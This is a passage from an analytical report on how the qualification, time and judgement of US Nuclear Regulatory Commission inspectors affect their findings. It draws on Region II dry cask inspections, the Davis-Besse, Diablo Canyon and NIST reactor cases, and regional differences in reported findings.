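An example with invented numbers shows how coverage and recognition multiply. Suppose a plant has 20 problems with its cask loading, and inspectors report everything they recognise. A short inspection covers 20 percent of the problems and a full one covers all of them. Inspectors without the dry cask training recognise 40 percent of the problems they look at, and those with it recognise 70 percent. The expected numbers of findings are:

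| | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Short inspection | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Full inspection | 8 | 14 |

Replacing untrained inspectors who have little time with trained inspectors who have enough time raises the number of findings from 1.6 to 14, a gain of 12.4. More time alone would add 6.4 findings, and better recognition alone would add only 1.2. The remaining 4.8 require both, because skill helps inspectors only with the problems they look at.

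There is no single correct way to divide those 4.8 findings between time and skill. Crediting all of them to skill leaves time with 52 percent of the total gain, while crediting all of them to time raises its share to 90 percent. An equal split attributes 71 percent of the gain to time and 29 percent to skill.

With these numbers, a manager who could make only one improvement should give the untrained inspectors more time. They would then report eight findings, while trained inspectors in a hurry would report fewer than three. But this result depends on the invented recognition rates. If untrained inspectors recognised only 10 percent of cask problems, training would multiply findings by seven and more time would multiply them by five. The Region II record doesn't rule this out, because nobody measured what the residents recognised.

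The example also oversimplifies by treating time and skill as separate. Someone who does not know what to check will probably finish early, so the residents' lack of training may explain some of their short hours. The interviews suggest that their other duties also contributed.

### The missing count

The NRC Office of the Inspector General does not give the number of violations the residents reported before 2021, which is the most important number for the comparison. Without it, we cannot tell how much reporting rose, or be sure that it rose at all.

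At 67 hours each, the 16 later inspections took about 1,070 hours and produced six violations, or about one for every 180 hours. The residents charged 504 hours in 2018 and 2019 combined, so at the same rate they would have reported about three violations. If they did report three, the qualified inspectors found no more per hour than the residents had, and longer inspections would be enough to explain the increase.

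If the residents reported none, that would be some evidence that the qualified inspectors were better at the work, but not very strong evidence, because inspectors who report an average of three violations over such a period would still report none about one time in 20 by chance.

The NRC has published a table of violations in dry cask work that goes back to 2008 and lists the site or vendor, the type of inspection and the rule involved. A researcher could probably use it with the inspection reports to count what the residents reported, which would improve the evidence with little effort.

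### Old problems and outside inspectors

Most of the six violations reportedly predated 2021, which supports the claim that earlier inspections had missed them. But the rate of findings in 2021 and 2022 is then a poor guide to what qualified inspectors would find in a normal year, because the first people to inspect a neglected area thoroughly will find several years' worth of problems at once.

In the example above, a full inspection by trained inspectors finds 14 of the 20 problems. Suppose the plant fixes those 14 and two new problems develop before the next inspection. That leaves eight problems, and the same inspectors with the same amount of time will find between five and six. The number they find has dropped by 60 percent, although they are just as good at inspecting as before.

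The national figures look roughly like what a backlog would produce, though the numbers are small. The NRC's *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations Operating Experience Report FY2022* covers 46 inspections of companies that store used fuel, which resulted in 15 findings. Six of these concerned tornado protection, which the agency was handling as a problem common to many sites. The other nine amount to about one for every five inspections, compared with about one for every three in Region II over its two years.

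Four of those nine findings cited reactor rules, and they appear to be the same four that the investigators list for Region II. Based on their reference numbers, the reports date from November 2021 and May 2022, both in the 2022 fiscal year. If about half of Region II's 16 inspections took place that year, the region had four findings in about eight inspections, and everyone else had five in about 38.

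This is suggestive, but the comparison is rough. The national figure includes sites where nobody was loading fuel, and there are probably fewer violations to find at those sites. The difference could also be partly due to chance. Even if Region II's true rate matched the national rate, 16 inspections would produce six or more violations about one time in ten.

The inspectors' backgrounds are another confounder. Nobody in Region II was working towards the dry cask qualification until 2022, so four inspectors from headquarters and one from Region I supported most of the inspections. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, headquarters inspectors worked mainly on how vendors manufacture casks. If that was still true a decade later, these inspectors knew far more about casks than the qualification requires. They were also new to the plants, and may have noticed things that resident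 inspectors had grown used to. Their office had forwarded the complaint about Region II to the investigators, so they may also have looked unusually hard for problems.

The pandemic may also have affected the results. Some inspections in the 2021 fiscal year were partly remote, and a few were fully remote. NRC staff noticed that inspectors that year reported more design violations, which they usually find by reading engineering documents, and fewer of the kind they have to see on site. The staff warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

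### Four violations of reactor rules

Four of the six violations cite Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which covers reactors, and the residents were already qualified to inspect reactors against those rules. Formally, at least, they did not need another qualification to report that a crane's maintenance procedure lacked acceptance criteria. This makes it less likely that the missing credential was the main obstacle, and more likely that the residents never looked at these documents or did not have time to read them closely.

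Dry cask training may still have mattered. Which rules a violation falls under depends partly on the equipment involved. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2690* (2026), inspectors assess findings about reactor equipment through the reactor programme, even if they made them while inspecting casks. A crane or a buried pipe belongs to the reactor plant, but an inspector may need to understand casks to see what is wrong with it. For instance, inspectors are unlikely to notice that a site procedure omits a cask's maximum lifting height unless they know that the limit exists and where to find it. NRC officials told the investigators that dry cask inspectors must understand how the plant's licence, the cask's certificate and its safety analysis fit together, and that a reactor qualification does not ensure this.

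The other two violations were of Part 72, the rules for dry storage, and are better evidence for the value of specialised knowledge. A reactor inspector would rarely have to decide whether boiling water around a canister requires a change to the cask's certificate. Still, both violations appear in the same inspection report, so one person with the right knowledge could have caught them.

The four reactor violations also cast doubt on the view that qualification ensures detection. Resident inspectors fully qualified in reactor inspection worked at these plants every day, and teams of qualified specialists visited regularly. If most of the violations predated 2021, some of these inspectors also had chances to find them, though the cranes and cask routes may have been outside the scope of their inspections.

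### What the NRC changed, and what it concluded

The NRC began reviewing its dry cask inspections before the Region II case became public. In September 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, recommended that the agency eliminate the inspections. A team with members from all four regions and headquarters started work in June 2019. *Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspection Program Enhancement Initiative Assessment and Recommendations* (Pearson, 2020) presents the team's results.

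The team concluded that the inspection programme was effective but could be more consistent. It recommended one routine inspection every three years, instead of every two to three, and 96 hours per inspection at sites that are loading fuel, down from 120. The 120 hours seem to be a planning figure within the older procedures' range of 100 to about 135. To support the longer interval, the team reported that inspectors had found no more issues at sites visited every three years than at sites visited every two.

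That result is reassuring only if the inspectors were reasonably good at finding issues. The team's overall verdict has a similar weakness, because the team called the programme effective in March 2020, when most of the violations that inspectors soon reported in Region II apparently already existed. Pearson also describes the residents who inspected loadings as having "some qualifications in certain aspects", which was more than the residents in Region II later claimed to have.

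People disagreed about how far the changes should go. The Nuclear Energy Institute supported most of them but wanted resident inspectors to do the routine inspections. Members of Congress wrote two letters opposing any reduction in effort. Some people within the agency thought the hours and training requirements could both be cut further because the estimated risk to the public was so low.

As a compromise on training, the team chose to let reactor inspectors obtain a "partial" qualification that covered only routine loading and monitoring. It combined courses, self-study and supervised practice in the riskiest subjects, such as choosing which fuel to load, lifting heavy loads, welding, and drying the canister. Those who also wanted to inspect construction and first loadings would need to study radiation protection, concrete and pad design. Region II could therefore keep using its resident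 inspectors, provided they first learned the specifics of this work.

This seems a good design because it adds the knowledge that reactor inspectors are most likely to lack without making them repeat what they already know. The NRC accepted the recommendation in March 2020 and put it into effect in January 2021. By October 2024 it had moved the requirements into the main training document for dry cask inspectors, *Inspection Manual Chapter 1246, Appendix B3* (2024), and let radiation protection inspectors use the same route. The rules that took effect in June 2026 still require qualified inspectors for dry cask work.

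Residents who take this route may not get much practice. The NRC's *Briefing on the Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2024) reports turnover of 34 percent among junior resident inspectors in 2023, which implies that they stay in a post for about three years. Each site has one routine inspection every three years, so a typical resident would do about one before leaving, unless the region also sends them to other plants. The residents who told investigators that they had become proficient had needed a few inspections to do so.

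The NRC released its *Staff Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry* (2023) in August. In November it issued a self-assessment of the dry cask programme for 2021 and 2022, the years when the qualified inspectors reported their six violations. According to Lubinski, staff again found the programme effective and thought the changes had made inspections more consistent and comprehensive. They recommended regular training on how to review changes to cask designs, which Region II had concluded in its own review needed more attention.

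The self-assessment covered the new route for reactor inspectors, but Lubinski does not report whether inspectors who took that route found as many problems as those with the full qualification. That comparison would be more informative than the one between 2020 and 2021, because both groups now use the same procedure and have the same planned hours.

A second round of inspections could also help show how much of the increase came from a backlog of old violations. The current rules give 2023 to 2025 as an example of a three-year cycle, so inspectors should by now have returned to most of the Region II plants they visited in 2021 and 2022. If they spent about as long and found far fewer violations, the first results mostly reflected a backlog from years of neglect. If they kept finding new violations at the same rate, and these had also existed for years, even the first qualified inspectors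 must have missed many.

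## Serious problems that qualified inspectors missed

Region II's resident inspectors lacked the dry cask qualification and apparently overlooked violations of low significance. Qualified inspectors have overlooked much worse. In three cases, investigators reconstructed what the inspectors knew and where they had looked:

| | Signs the inspectors had | What they did not look at | What mainly failed |
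|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2000–2002: acid ate a cavity in a reactor's steel lid | Rust, acid deposits, clogged filters, a raised leak rate | The lid's surface, closely | Recognition |
| Diablo Canyon, 2020: a backup cooling pipe corroded and leaked | Dented insulation on the pipe | The area of the later leak, during a "complete" inspection in April | Disputed |
| Government research reactor in Maryland, 2021: fuel partly melted | Log entries about badly latched fuel, warnings from the reactor's own auditors | Any check of the fuel latches, for five years | Coverage, and also recognition |

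It is clearest that the inspectors were qualified in the case of the research reactor, because the NRC had a small group of qualified inspectors for such sites, although a 2024 audit found gaps in that group's training records. At Davis-Besse and Diablo Canyon, the inspectors who mattered most were resident inspectors, who normally have to qualify before they work alone. They had presumably qualified, and investigators blamed gaps in knowledge, time and communication rather than a lack of qualification.

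### Davis-Besse: rust on the reactor vessel head

The cooling water in reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, in northwestern Ohio, contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel head is a carbon steel cap more than six inches thick, bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. Metal tubes called nozzles run through it. At Davis-Besse, some nozzles cracked, water leaked out, and the acid corroded the steel.

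In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water there, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining and the backup safety systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way.

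The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the resident inspectors knew about all of the following signs. Before 1998, workers seldom had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they had to clean boric acid off them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day, and in 1999 they began to collect fine particles of iron oxide.

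They also had an innocent explanation, a leaking relief valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999. After the repair, water was still escaping from unknown places at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, about three times the old rate. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon per minute, so its inspectors did not press the matter. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the cavity was only 0.025 gallons per minute, one-fortieth of the limit.

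A FirstEnergy official reported showing one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head during the refuelling outage in spring 2000. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the account. He said he would not have considered the rust significant, because he did not know what it might indicate, and had assumed FirstEnergy would deal with the head before restarting. The other resident said he had quite possibly read the report containing the photographs, and that he too would have relied on the plant's plan to clean the head. FirstEnergy never finished the cleaning, although it recorded the work as complete.

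According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior resident inspector learned of the deposits at the start of that outage but did not follow up or tell his supervisor.

In April 2000, another NRC inspector came even closer to the problem while watching tests of a weld on the vessel head, in the same week that the plant filmed heavy acid deposits there. The inspector also reviewed a plant report that described boric acid blocking the view of the head's fasteners, and judged the plant's response appropriate. When the task force asked later, the inspector did not recall seeing acid on the head or anything unusual in the report. Coverage alone probably doesn't explain this miss, since the inspector was at the right equipment and had read about the acid.

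### Who knew what the rust meant

The NRC had the knowledge that the Davis-Besse inspectors lacked. It had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979. In 1987 two plants found significant corrosion on their vessel heads, and an industry study concluded that leaking coolant could eat through up to four inches of steel a year. The NRC wrote to plants about the danger in 1988.

The inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's examination of the vessel head in 2000 told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's letters and bulletins on the subject, although the agency issued only about six a year in total. Officials who oversaw Davis-Besse said the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". Regional staff said they had little time to read the agency's longer technical reports. In 1999 the NRC had also closed the office that analysed operating experience, the record of past problems at reactors.

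GAO thought a technical specialist might have understood the signs, but nobody reported them to one. This suggests that more expertise would have helped if it covered this kind of corrosion. NRC officials said that even then, the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

Davis-Besse also received fewer inspection hours than normal because the NRC post of senior project engineer for the plant was vacant for almost a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and the region was concentrating on plants with worse reputations. But GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough, because inspectors might still not have pursued the signs.

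The reporting rules made the miss harder for anyone else to correct, though they did not cause it. In 1999, inspectors recorded the symptoms but described them as a "distraction to plant personnel". From spring 2000, the Reactor Oversight Process let them report only issues that were more than minor. The leak was within its limit, so they stopped reporting it. A specialist who read every Davis-Besse report from then on would have found nothing to worry about. The NRC's higher reporting threshold, adopted in 2026, could have the same side effect.

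The most direct evidence about training comes from FirstEnergy's own staff. After acid corroded some fasteners on a valve, the company trained its technical staff in boric acid corrosion. The course covered the signs of corroding steel, and its final test included a question about them. The NRC task force found that some people who had taken the course still did not understand what red or brown acid deposits meant. Others who later tried to clean the vessel head had never taken the course.

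The task force does not give these people's test scores, so they may have got that question wrong and passed anyway, or forgotten the answer later. Either way, they had been trained and tested on the relevant subject and still lacked the knowledge they needed. An inspector's qualification covers far more subjects, so each one probably gets less attention.

### The training that followed

The task force made 51 recommendations. The NRC's *Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2008) describes two additions to inspector training. One was an online course on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, meant to teach inspectors to keep a questioning attitude. The other was a module on corrosion, with photographs of the Davis-Besse head. All current inspectors took both, and the NRC added them to the qualification programme for new inspectors.

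The NRC judged that the training had been implemented effectively because the regions had documented that everyone completed it. After that, it relied on its usual reviews of the qualification programme, which do not measure whether inspectors got better at noticing corrosion. The agency could have tested this cheaply by showing inspectors photographs of acid deposits, some from corroding steel and some harmless, before and after the course.

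By 2008, every finding from the new boric acid inspections had been of very low safety significance, but it is hard to tell whether the training was responsible. Trained inspectors may have been catching problems early. The NRC had also ordered plants to examine their vessel heads much more thoroughly, which would have prevented serious corrosion even if the training had taught inspectors nothing.

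The evidence for changing the instructions is slightly better. The NRC began requiring inspectors to look twice a year for trends in each plant's problem reports. A group of staff who reviewed the change in 2005 said it had revealed worsening equipment that inspectors might not otherwise have documented. This is only the opinion of people involved in the programme, but it does concern what inspectors found.

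The NRC also rebuilt its system for learning from operating experience. It reviewed the new system's effectiveness in the years after Davis-Besse, but two decades later it apparently had no regular process for such reviews. In the NRC's *Staff Response to Recommendations from OIG-25-A-10*, staff agreed to create one by June 2026.

### Diablo Canyon: five hours or nine and a half

On 23 July 2020, an operator at the Diablo Canyon plant in California saw water dripping from an outdoor pipe gallery. The water came from a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide in the auxiliary feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor when the normal water supply is unavailable. Damaged insulation had let in rain and trapped it against the steel, which corroded out of sight.

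Three months earlier, the resident inspectors had reported a complete walkdown of the system. A walkdown is a physical inspection to confirm that equipment is in the right position and able to work. The NRC's inspector general found from the plant's door records that the inspectors had not entered this reactor's pipe rack during the April inspection. They had spent seven minutes in the pipe rack of the plant's other reactor.

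According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022), the inspectors spent about five hours directly inspecting both reactors' auxiliary feedwater systems, although the procedure allotted 12. Senior regional officials told the investigators that five hours was not enough. The investigators also faulted the inspectors for not questioning the damaged insulation.

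NRC staff rejected most of this. In the NRC's *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*, they counted 9.5 hours of direct inspection because they included work such as reviewing drawings and maintenance records, but they agreed that the inspectors had spent only five of those hours near the equipment. In *Reply to the NRC's Response*, the inspector general, Feitel (2022), wrote that his office had always used "direct inspection" to mean a physical walkdown, and that inspectors and other officials had used the term the same way.

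The two sides agree on the number of hours but disagree mainly on what to call them. The five hours are the more relevant figure for finding crushed insulation on an outdoor pipe, because studying the drawings would not have revealed it.

The staff had a better argument that the pandemic limited inspectors' time on site. In March 2020 the NRC moved to maximum telework and told resident inspectors to visit their plants once every three working days. In April it encouraged them to do as much as possible remotely. The staff say the five-hour walkdown took up 13 percent of the inspectors' time on site that month, which implies a total of only about 40 hours. The low coverage was at least partly due to NRC policy, which would have applied to better-trained inspectors too.

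Nothing in the official record indicates this, however. Anyone who used the NRC's inspection reports to measure coverage would count the April 2020 inspection as a complete walkdown. The auxiliary feedwater system would also appear well inspected, because it and one other system together accounted for half of the plant's partial walkdowns from 2015 to 2020.

### Was it a miss?

The staff also pointed out that inspectors had entered the pipe rack on routine tours in January, February, March, June and July of 2020. These tours are a reasonable defence against the charge that the inspectors neglected the area, but they make limited coverage a less convincing explanation for the miss, because the inspectors had several chances to see the damaged insulation and raised no concern.

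Whether the inspectors failed to recognise a problem depends on which problem is meant. The investigators meant the damaged insulation. The damage was visible, and the inspection procedure listed degraded insulation among the defects to check for if they could affect how the system worked. The staff meant the corroded pipe, which was hidden under insulation that inspectors may not remove. There was also no water to notice in April, because the pipe did not leak until the system had been running for six days in July.

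The staff argued that dented insulation is common and usually harmless. One official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the insulation looked as though someone had stepped on it. Under NRC rules, a plant may presume that a system works until there is substantial evidence that it does not, so an inspector could not have used a dent to force the plant to act.

If dents rarely mean corrosion, inspectors who report every dent will waste a lot of time. The plant's follow-up gives a rough idea of the odds. After the leak, it inspected 40 sections of pipe and repaired seven locations, or about one section in six if each repair was in a different section. The plant probably chose sections it was already worried about, and the investigators do not say how many had visibly damaged insulation. Still, at these odds it would have been worth asking the plant to look under a few dents.

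An inspector could have asked, even without the power to compel the plant. One senior regional official said he expected inspectors to report what they saw, however minor it seemed. The plant might have refused, but after the leak it decided that its outdoor feedwater pipes did not need insulation and removed it.

The inspectors seem to have done roughly what the NRC had taught them. They knew about corrosion in general, but the agency had not trained them specifically on corrosion under insulation. One official told the investigators that he now looks at insulation more carefully. The staff denied that inspectors should have caught the problem, but still recommended training them to spot it and checking whether the initial qualification should cover it. These recommendations suggest that the staff thought training could help.

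### The research reactor: records instead of observation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Its operators rearrange and replace fuel about eight times a year. At the time of the accident, they could not see whether each fuel element was latched in place, so they followed a written procedure to check by feel, using long tools.

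In January 2021, operators left one fuel element unlatched, and it later shifted out of position. When they restarted the reactor on 3 February, the element received too little cooling water and partly melted. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their skin or clothing. The dose to the public was under half a millirem, against an annual limit of 100. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

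The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Oversight* (2023) describes several warnings in documents that NRC inspectors had reviewed. Refuelling logs from the five years before the accident recorded four partly latched elements and more than ten uses of a special tool for such cases. One NRC official said they may have missed these entries, and another had not followed up on them. The reactor's own audit committee had warned of complacency in 2019 and repeatedly raised problems with operator training. The NRC's inspection reports from those years called the audits useful and recorded no findings about fuel movement.

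That was partly because the inspectors failed to recognize the problem, but they also had little time and spent most of it on paperwork. From 2016 to 2020, the NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for 30 research reactors. Its procedure allowed four hours for inspecting fuel movement, which one official called "totally inadequate for a facility like NIST". Inspectors directly observed an average of 14 activities a year at NIST, compared with about 37 in the guidance. They watched no latch checks in the five years before the accident, although they had three to seven chances a year to see fuel movements.

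The procedure required operators to line up a tool with a mark that did not exist. An NRC official said the procedure had seemed reasonable on paper, and that only watching the work or talking to the operators would have revealed the mistake. Three officials responsible for inspecting research reactors had never watched anyone move fuel at one of the larger reactors, and their qualification evidently did not require it.

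An inspector who watched refuellings could still have missed the problems. The logs cover 27 refuellings. If the four partly latched elements turned up in different ones, an inspector who watched one refuelling a year for five years would have had a slightly better than even chance of being present for at least one of them. The inspector would have been much more likely to notice the missing mark, since operators presumably had to work around it every time. Video later showed that operators had also turned the tool in the wrong direction during the checks, but an inspector would have needed to know the right direction to object.

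At Aerotest, a research reactor in California, an inspector did notice a problem. In 2005 the NRC opened a follow-up item because several fuel elements had deformed and become stuck in the core. It closed the item in 2007, when the company planned to replace the elements but had not yet done so. A company data sheet from that year had the word "crack" next to one element. The company later found damage in 22 elements, and the NRC did not issue a violation until 2013. The inspector told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that closing the item had been a mistake. The inspector had received no training on damaged fuel and had not seen the NRC's own technical report on the subject until the investigators provided a copy.

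### How the staff responded

In their January 2024 *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry*, NRC staff stressed that research reactors pose little risk and that the law requires the agency to regulate them as lightly as safety allows. They also said that inspections are only samples, and that fuel movements are hard to schedule around because research plans change. These points are relevant to how much the NRC should spend on these inspections, but they do not explain why inspectors overlooked comments in logs they had already reviewed.

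The staff also concluded that the inspection programme had no gaps, because existing procedures already covered the root causes of the accident. If so, the inspectors' performance looks worse, because they were qualified and had instructions that covered the relevant problems, yet reported none of them. More likely, the instructions covered these subjects in principle, but inspectors lacked the time or knowledge to follow them well.

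The NRC staff promised more direct observation of important work. They also planned training on early signs of fuel damage and on how to spot a weak safety culture, in which an organisation does not put safety first. In a covering memo, the NRC's reactor office set a target of October 2024 for all the changes. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, staff have been revising the training journal for research reactor inspectors as part of this work. As after Davis-Besse, the plan was to improve the training, but it did not include a test of whether inspectors then notice more.

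### Why failures cannot settle the question

These cases are enough to reject the claim that qualified inspectors reliably catch serious problems. They cannot show that qualification is useless, because investigators picked them after something had gone wrong. When a qualified inspector questions a rust stain and the plant repairs a nozzle in time, there is no accident and usually no investigation.

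Qualified inspectors also do most of the inspecting, so they will be involved in most of the failures even if they are much better at the job. Suppose there are 1,000 serious problems in the places that inspectors examine. Qualified inspectors examine the places with 950 of them and miss 20 percent, or 190. Unqualified inspectors examine the places with the other 50 and miss 60 percent, or 30. Someone who studied only the 220 missed problems would find that 86 percent were missed by qualified inspectors, even though qualified inspectors miss problems at a third of the rate of unqualified ones.

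Hindsight adds another bias, because investigators knew which photograph and log entries mattered, while the inspectors at Davis-Besse had to pick them out of the several hundred problem reports that plant staff typically write each month. To judge fairly how obvious the rust was, someone would have to mix the photograph with many ordinary ones and show them to inspectors who had never heard of the case.

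The same caution applies to the lack of specific training, which came up in all three investigations. After almost any accident, investigators can name a relevant subject that the inspectors had not studied in depth. That does not show that a course would have prevented the miss, and some of FirstEnergy's staff had taken the right course. A course on one problem also may not help with the next. The corrosion module that the NRC introduced after Davis-Besse concentrated on boric acid and cracked nozzles, and sixteen years later the inspectors at Diablo Canyon walked past damaged insulation.

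Collecting inspectors' successes as well as their failures would help give a more balanced view. The NRC's regions already circulate newsletters about valuable findings, which could show what good inspectors notice and how. But the newsletter writers choose those examples because something went right.

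## Why equally qualified inspectors report different numbers of findings

The NRC's counts of findings cover every plant over many years, whereas investigations cover only the failures that investigators choose to examine. Inspectors in all four NRC regions qualify under the same programme, but from 2000 to 2012 those in the West reported 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. This suggests that the shared programme isn't enough to make inspectors inspect and report on similar plants in the same way. Much of the gap probably came from different views about what was worth reporting, though inspectors in some regions may also have noticed more.

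### The gap between the regions

GAO published its review of the regional differences in September 2013. "Low-level" means Green findings and violations at the lowest severity level, which made up 98 percent of the total. The table uses GAO's figures as reproduced in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014* (2015), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The per-plant figures are GAO's totals divided by the number of plants.

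| Region | Plants | Reactors | Low-level findings | Findings per reactor | Findings per plant | Inspection hours per reactor | Findings per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (IV) | 14 | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 | 230 | 18,900 | 8.1 |
| Midwest (III) | 16 | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 | 197 | 21,100 | 6.2 |
| Northeast (I) | 17 | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 | 148 | 21,600 | 4.5 |
| Southeast (II) | 18 | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 | 105 | 16,100 | 3.5 |

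Counting per reactor probably exaggerates the gap between the West and the Southeast. Plants in the Southeast have more reactors, and reactors at the same plant share procedures, managers and many inspections. Per plant, the West had 2.2 times as many findings as the Southeast. CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results* lists the five plants with the most low-level findings per reactor, with Cooper in Nebraska at the top (363). All five had a single reactor.

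The number of serious findings differed less between regions. The NRC issued only about 200 of them in the whole period, and it reviews them more thoroughly. If Western plants were run twice as badly, they should have had many more serious findings too. The regions therefore seem to have disagreed mostly about the least important problems. But serious faults are harder to overlook, so inspectors in one region could have been worse at noticing small problems and still have reported about as many serious ones.

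### Inspection hours explain little of it

NRC officials suggested that differences in inspection hours might explain the gap. GAO replied that the West had the most low-level findings despite having the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours. GAO was right about total hours, but the West's total was low partly because it had few reactors. Per reactor, the West had 17 percent more hours than the Southeast, which had the fewest.

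Differences in inspection hours still don't explain the gap. If findings rose in proportion to hours, 17 percent more time would have raised the Southeast's 57 findings per reactor to about 67, far short of the West's 154. The Northeast had the most hours per reactor but fewer findings than either the West or the Midwest.

Inspection hours may still affect the number of findings. They differed by at most a third between regions, too little to test their effect when reporting habits may have differed much more. In Region II's dry cask inspections, by contrast, qualified inspectors probably spent more than three times as long as the residents had.

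The recorded hours are not fully comparable. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, some regions counted only the time inspectors spent examining equipment and test reports, while others also counted preparation and report writing, so one region might record 10 hours for work that another recorded as 20. If the West used the narrower count and the Southeast the broader one, Western inspectors could have spent more than twice as long per reactor as Southeastern inspectors, which would explain most of the gap.

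It seems unlikely that half of the Southeast's recorded hours went on preparation and writing. Every region recorded between 2,200 and 2,600 hours per plant per year, and the NRC planned for about 2,165 hours of inspection when the programme began. In that case, the Southeast's inspectors would have done only slightly more than half of the planned inspection work for over a decade, and someone would probably have noticed.

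### Asking every region to judge the same cases

In a December 2013 letter to Congress, the NRC (2013) accepted that the regions differed and promised to find out why. It already knew about the problem, and its regional offices had started their own comparison in 2009. But it skipped checks that might have tracked the gap. It audited no inspection reports in 2013 because staff were busy with other work, including inspections prompted by the Fukushima accident. It also suspended its annual self-assessment for 2014, according to its *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2015* (2016).

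By April 2014 the NRC had run a "tabletop" exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions reviewed issues on paper, using the agency's guidance to identify performance deficiencies and decide how significant each one was. The NRC documented its conclusions that December and released them a month later as *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences* (2015).

The study was well designed because everyone judged the same problems, so neither the condition of the plants nor the choice of what to inspect could affect the result. Somebody had already noticed the problems and written them down, so the study hardly tested recognition and mostly tested judgement about whether and how to report them.

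Staff in the Northeast and Southeast rated the issues as less severe than staff in the Midwest and West did, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Those two regions also had the fewest findings per reactor. With only four regions, that match would occur by chance one time in six, so it isn't strong evidence on its own. But the exercise also showed directly that staff in different regions could reach different answers about the same problem.

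The Union of Concerned Scientists went further and suggested that a finding rated Green in the Northeast or Southeast might be White or Yellow elsewhere. The exercise is weak evidence for this because it concentrated on issues of very low significance. Regions more likely disagreed about whether an issue was minor or Green.

The NRC's short public summary, *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), confirms that the regions applied some guidance differently. Neither it nor GAO's account of the exercise gives a rate of agreement, so the regions could have disagreed on one case in ten or on half of them.

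Even with an agreement rate, one would need to know how much agreement to expect by chance. Two inspectors who each called 80 percent of cases minor at random would agree 68 percent of the time. Inspectors could also agree and both be wrong, so the share of correct answers would be more useful, provided the organisers had decided on the correct answers beforehand.

A later panel might provide a better estimate. Staff from several regions met to review proposed findings about the emergency equipment that plants added after Fukushima. The NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Cross Regional Panel Meeting Summary* describes one case in which a plant's fuel could turn cloudy between −7 and 4 °F, although the equipment might have to work at −20 °F. The region proposed a Green finding, and the panel agreed. A researcher could use the 92-page summary to count how often the panel changed a region's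 proposal.

### The same qualification, but perhaps not the same training

The NRC attributed the inconsistencies to unclear guidance on issues of very low significance and to training and knowledge that did not always spread between regions. It said the inconsistencies lasted longer because its annual self-assessments had concentrated on significant issues. Inspectors with the same qualification may therefore have learned different lessons about what to report.

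The study "saw no connection between inspector experience and the regional differences". This is the closest the NRC has come to publishing a comparison of experience with findings. But if every region had a similar mix of new and experienced inspectors, experience could not explain a gap between regions, even if it made individuals much better at noticing problems. The NRC's summary gives no figures for experience by region.

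Some of the gap may reflect real differences between plants. According to CBS News, GAO thought common ownership, which is most widespread in the Southeast, might give plants more resources for maintenance. The NRC had also suggested reactor age as an explanation, but GAO found that the data did not support it. Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Perry in Ohio were among the five plants with the most low-level findings per reactor and the five with the most serious ones, which suggests that at least those two really did have more problems.

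Inspectors may also have differed in what they recognised. GAO found that they had trouble searching the NRC's databases for past problems, and that several informally asked other inspectors instead. If knowledge spreads mainly through colleagues, inspectors in each region will probably learn to look for somewhat different things. Region II is also where resident inspectors apparently missed dry cask violations, so its low counts may not be entirely due to leniency.

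Comparing self-revealed findings would help to separate these explanations, because a pump that fails during a test gets noticed whoever the inspector is. If Western plants also had twice as many self-revealed findings, the plants themselves were probably worse. If the gap appeared only in problems that inspectors had to notice, it more likely came from the inspectors. The NRC charts all Green findings and inspector-identified ones separately, by region, so its staff should have the data. The comparison would be imperfect, because inspectors also decide whether a self-revealed problem is more than minor.

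### How a reporting threshold changes the count

Where inspectors draw the line between minor and more than minor strongly affects the number of findings because many problems lie close to it. Suppose inspectors in two regions each notice 150 deficiencies, of which 100 are clearly minor, 30 are borderline and 20 are clearly more than minor, including two serious ones. If only the inspectors in the first region report the borderline cases, that region has 48 low-level findings and the second has 18, a ratio of 2.7, although both report the same two serious ones.

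These numbers show that the threshold could have caused the gap between the West and the Southeast, even if inspectors in both regions saw exactly the same things. They are not evidence that it did, because they were invented to match the gap.

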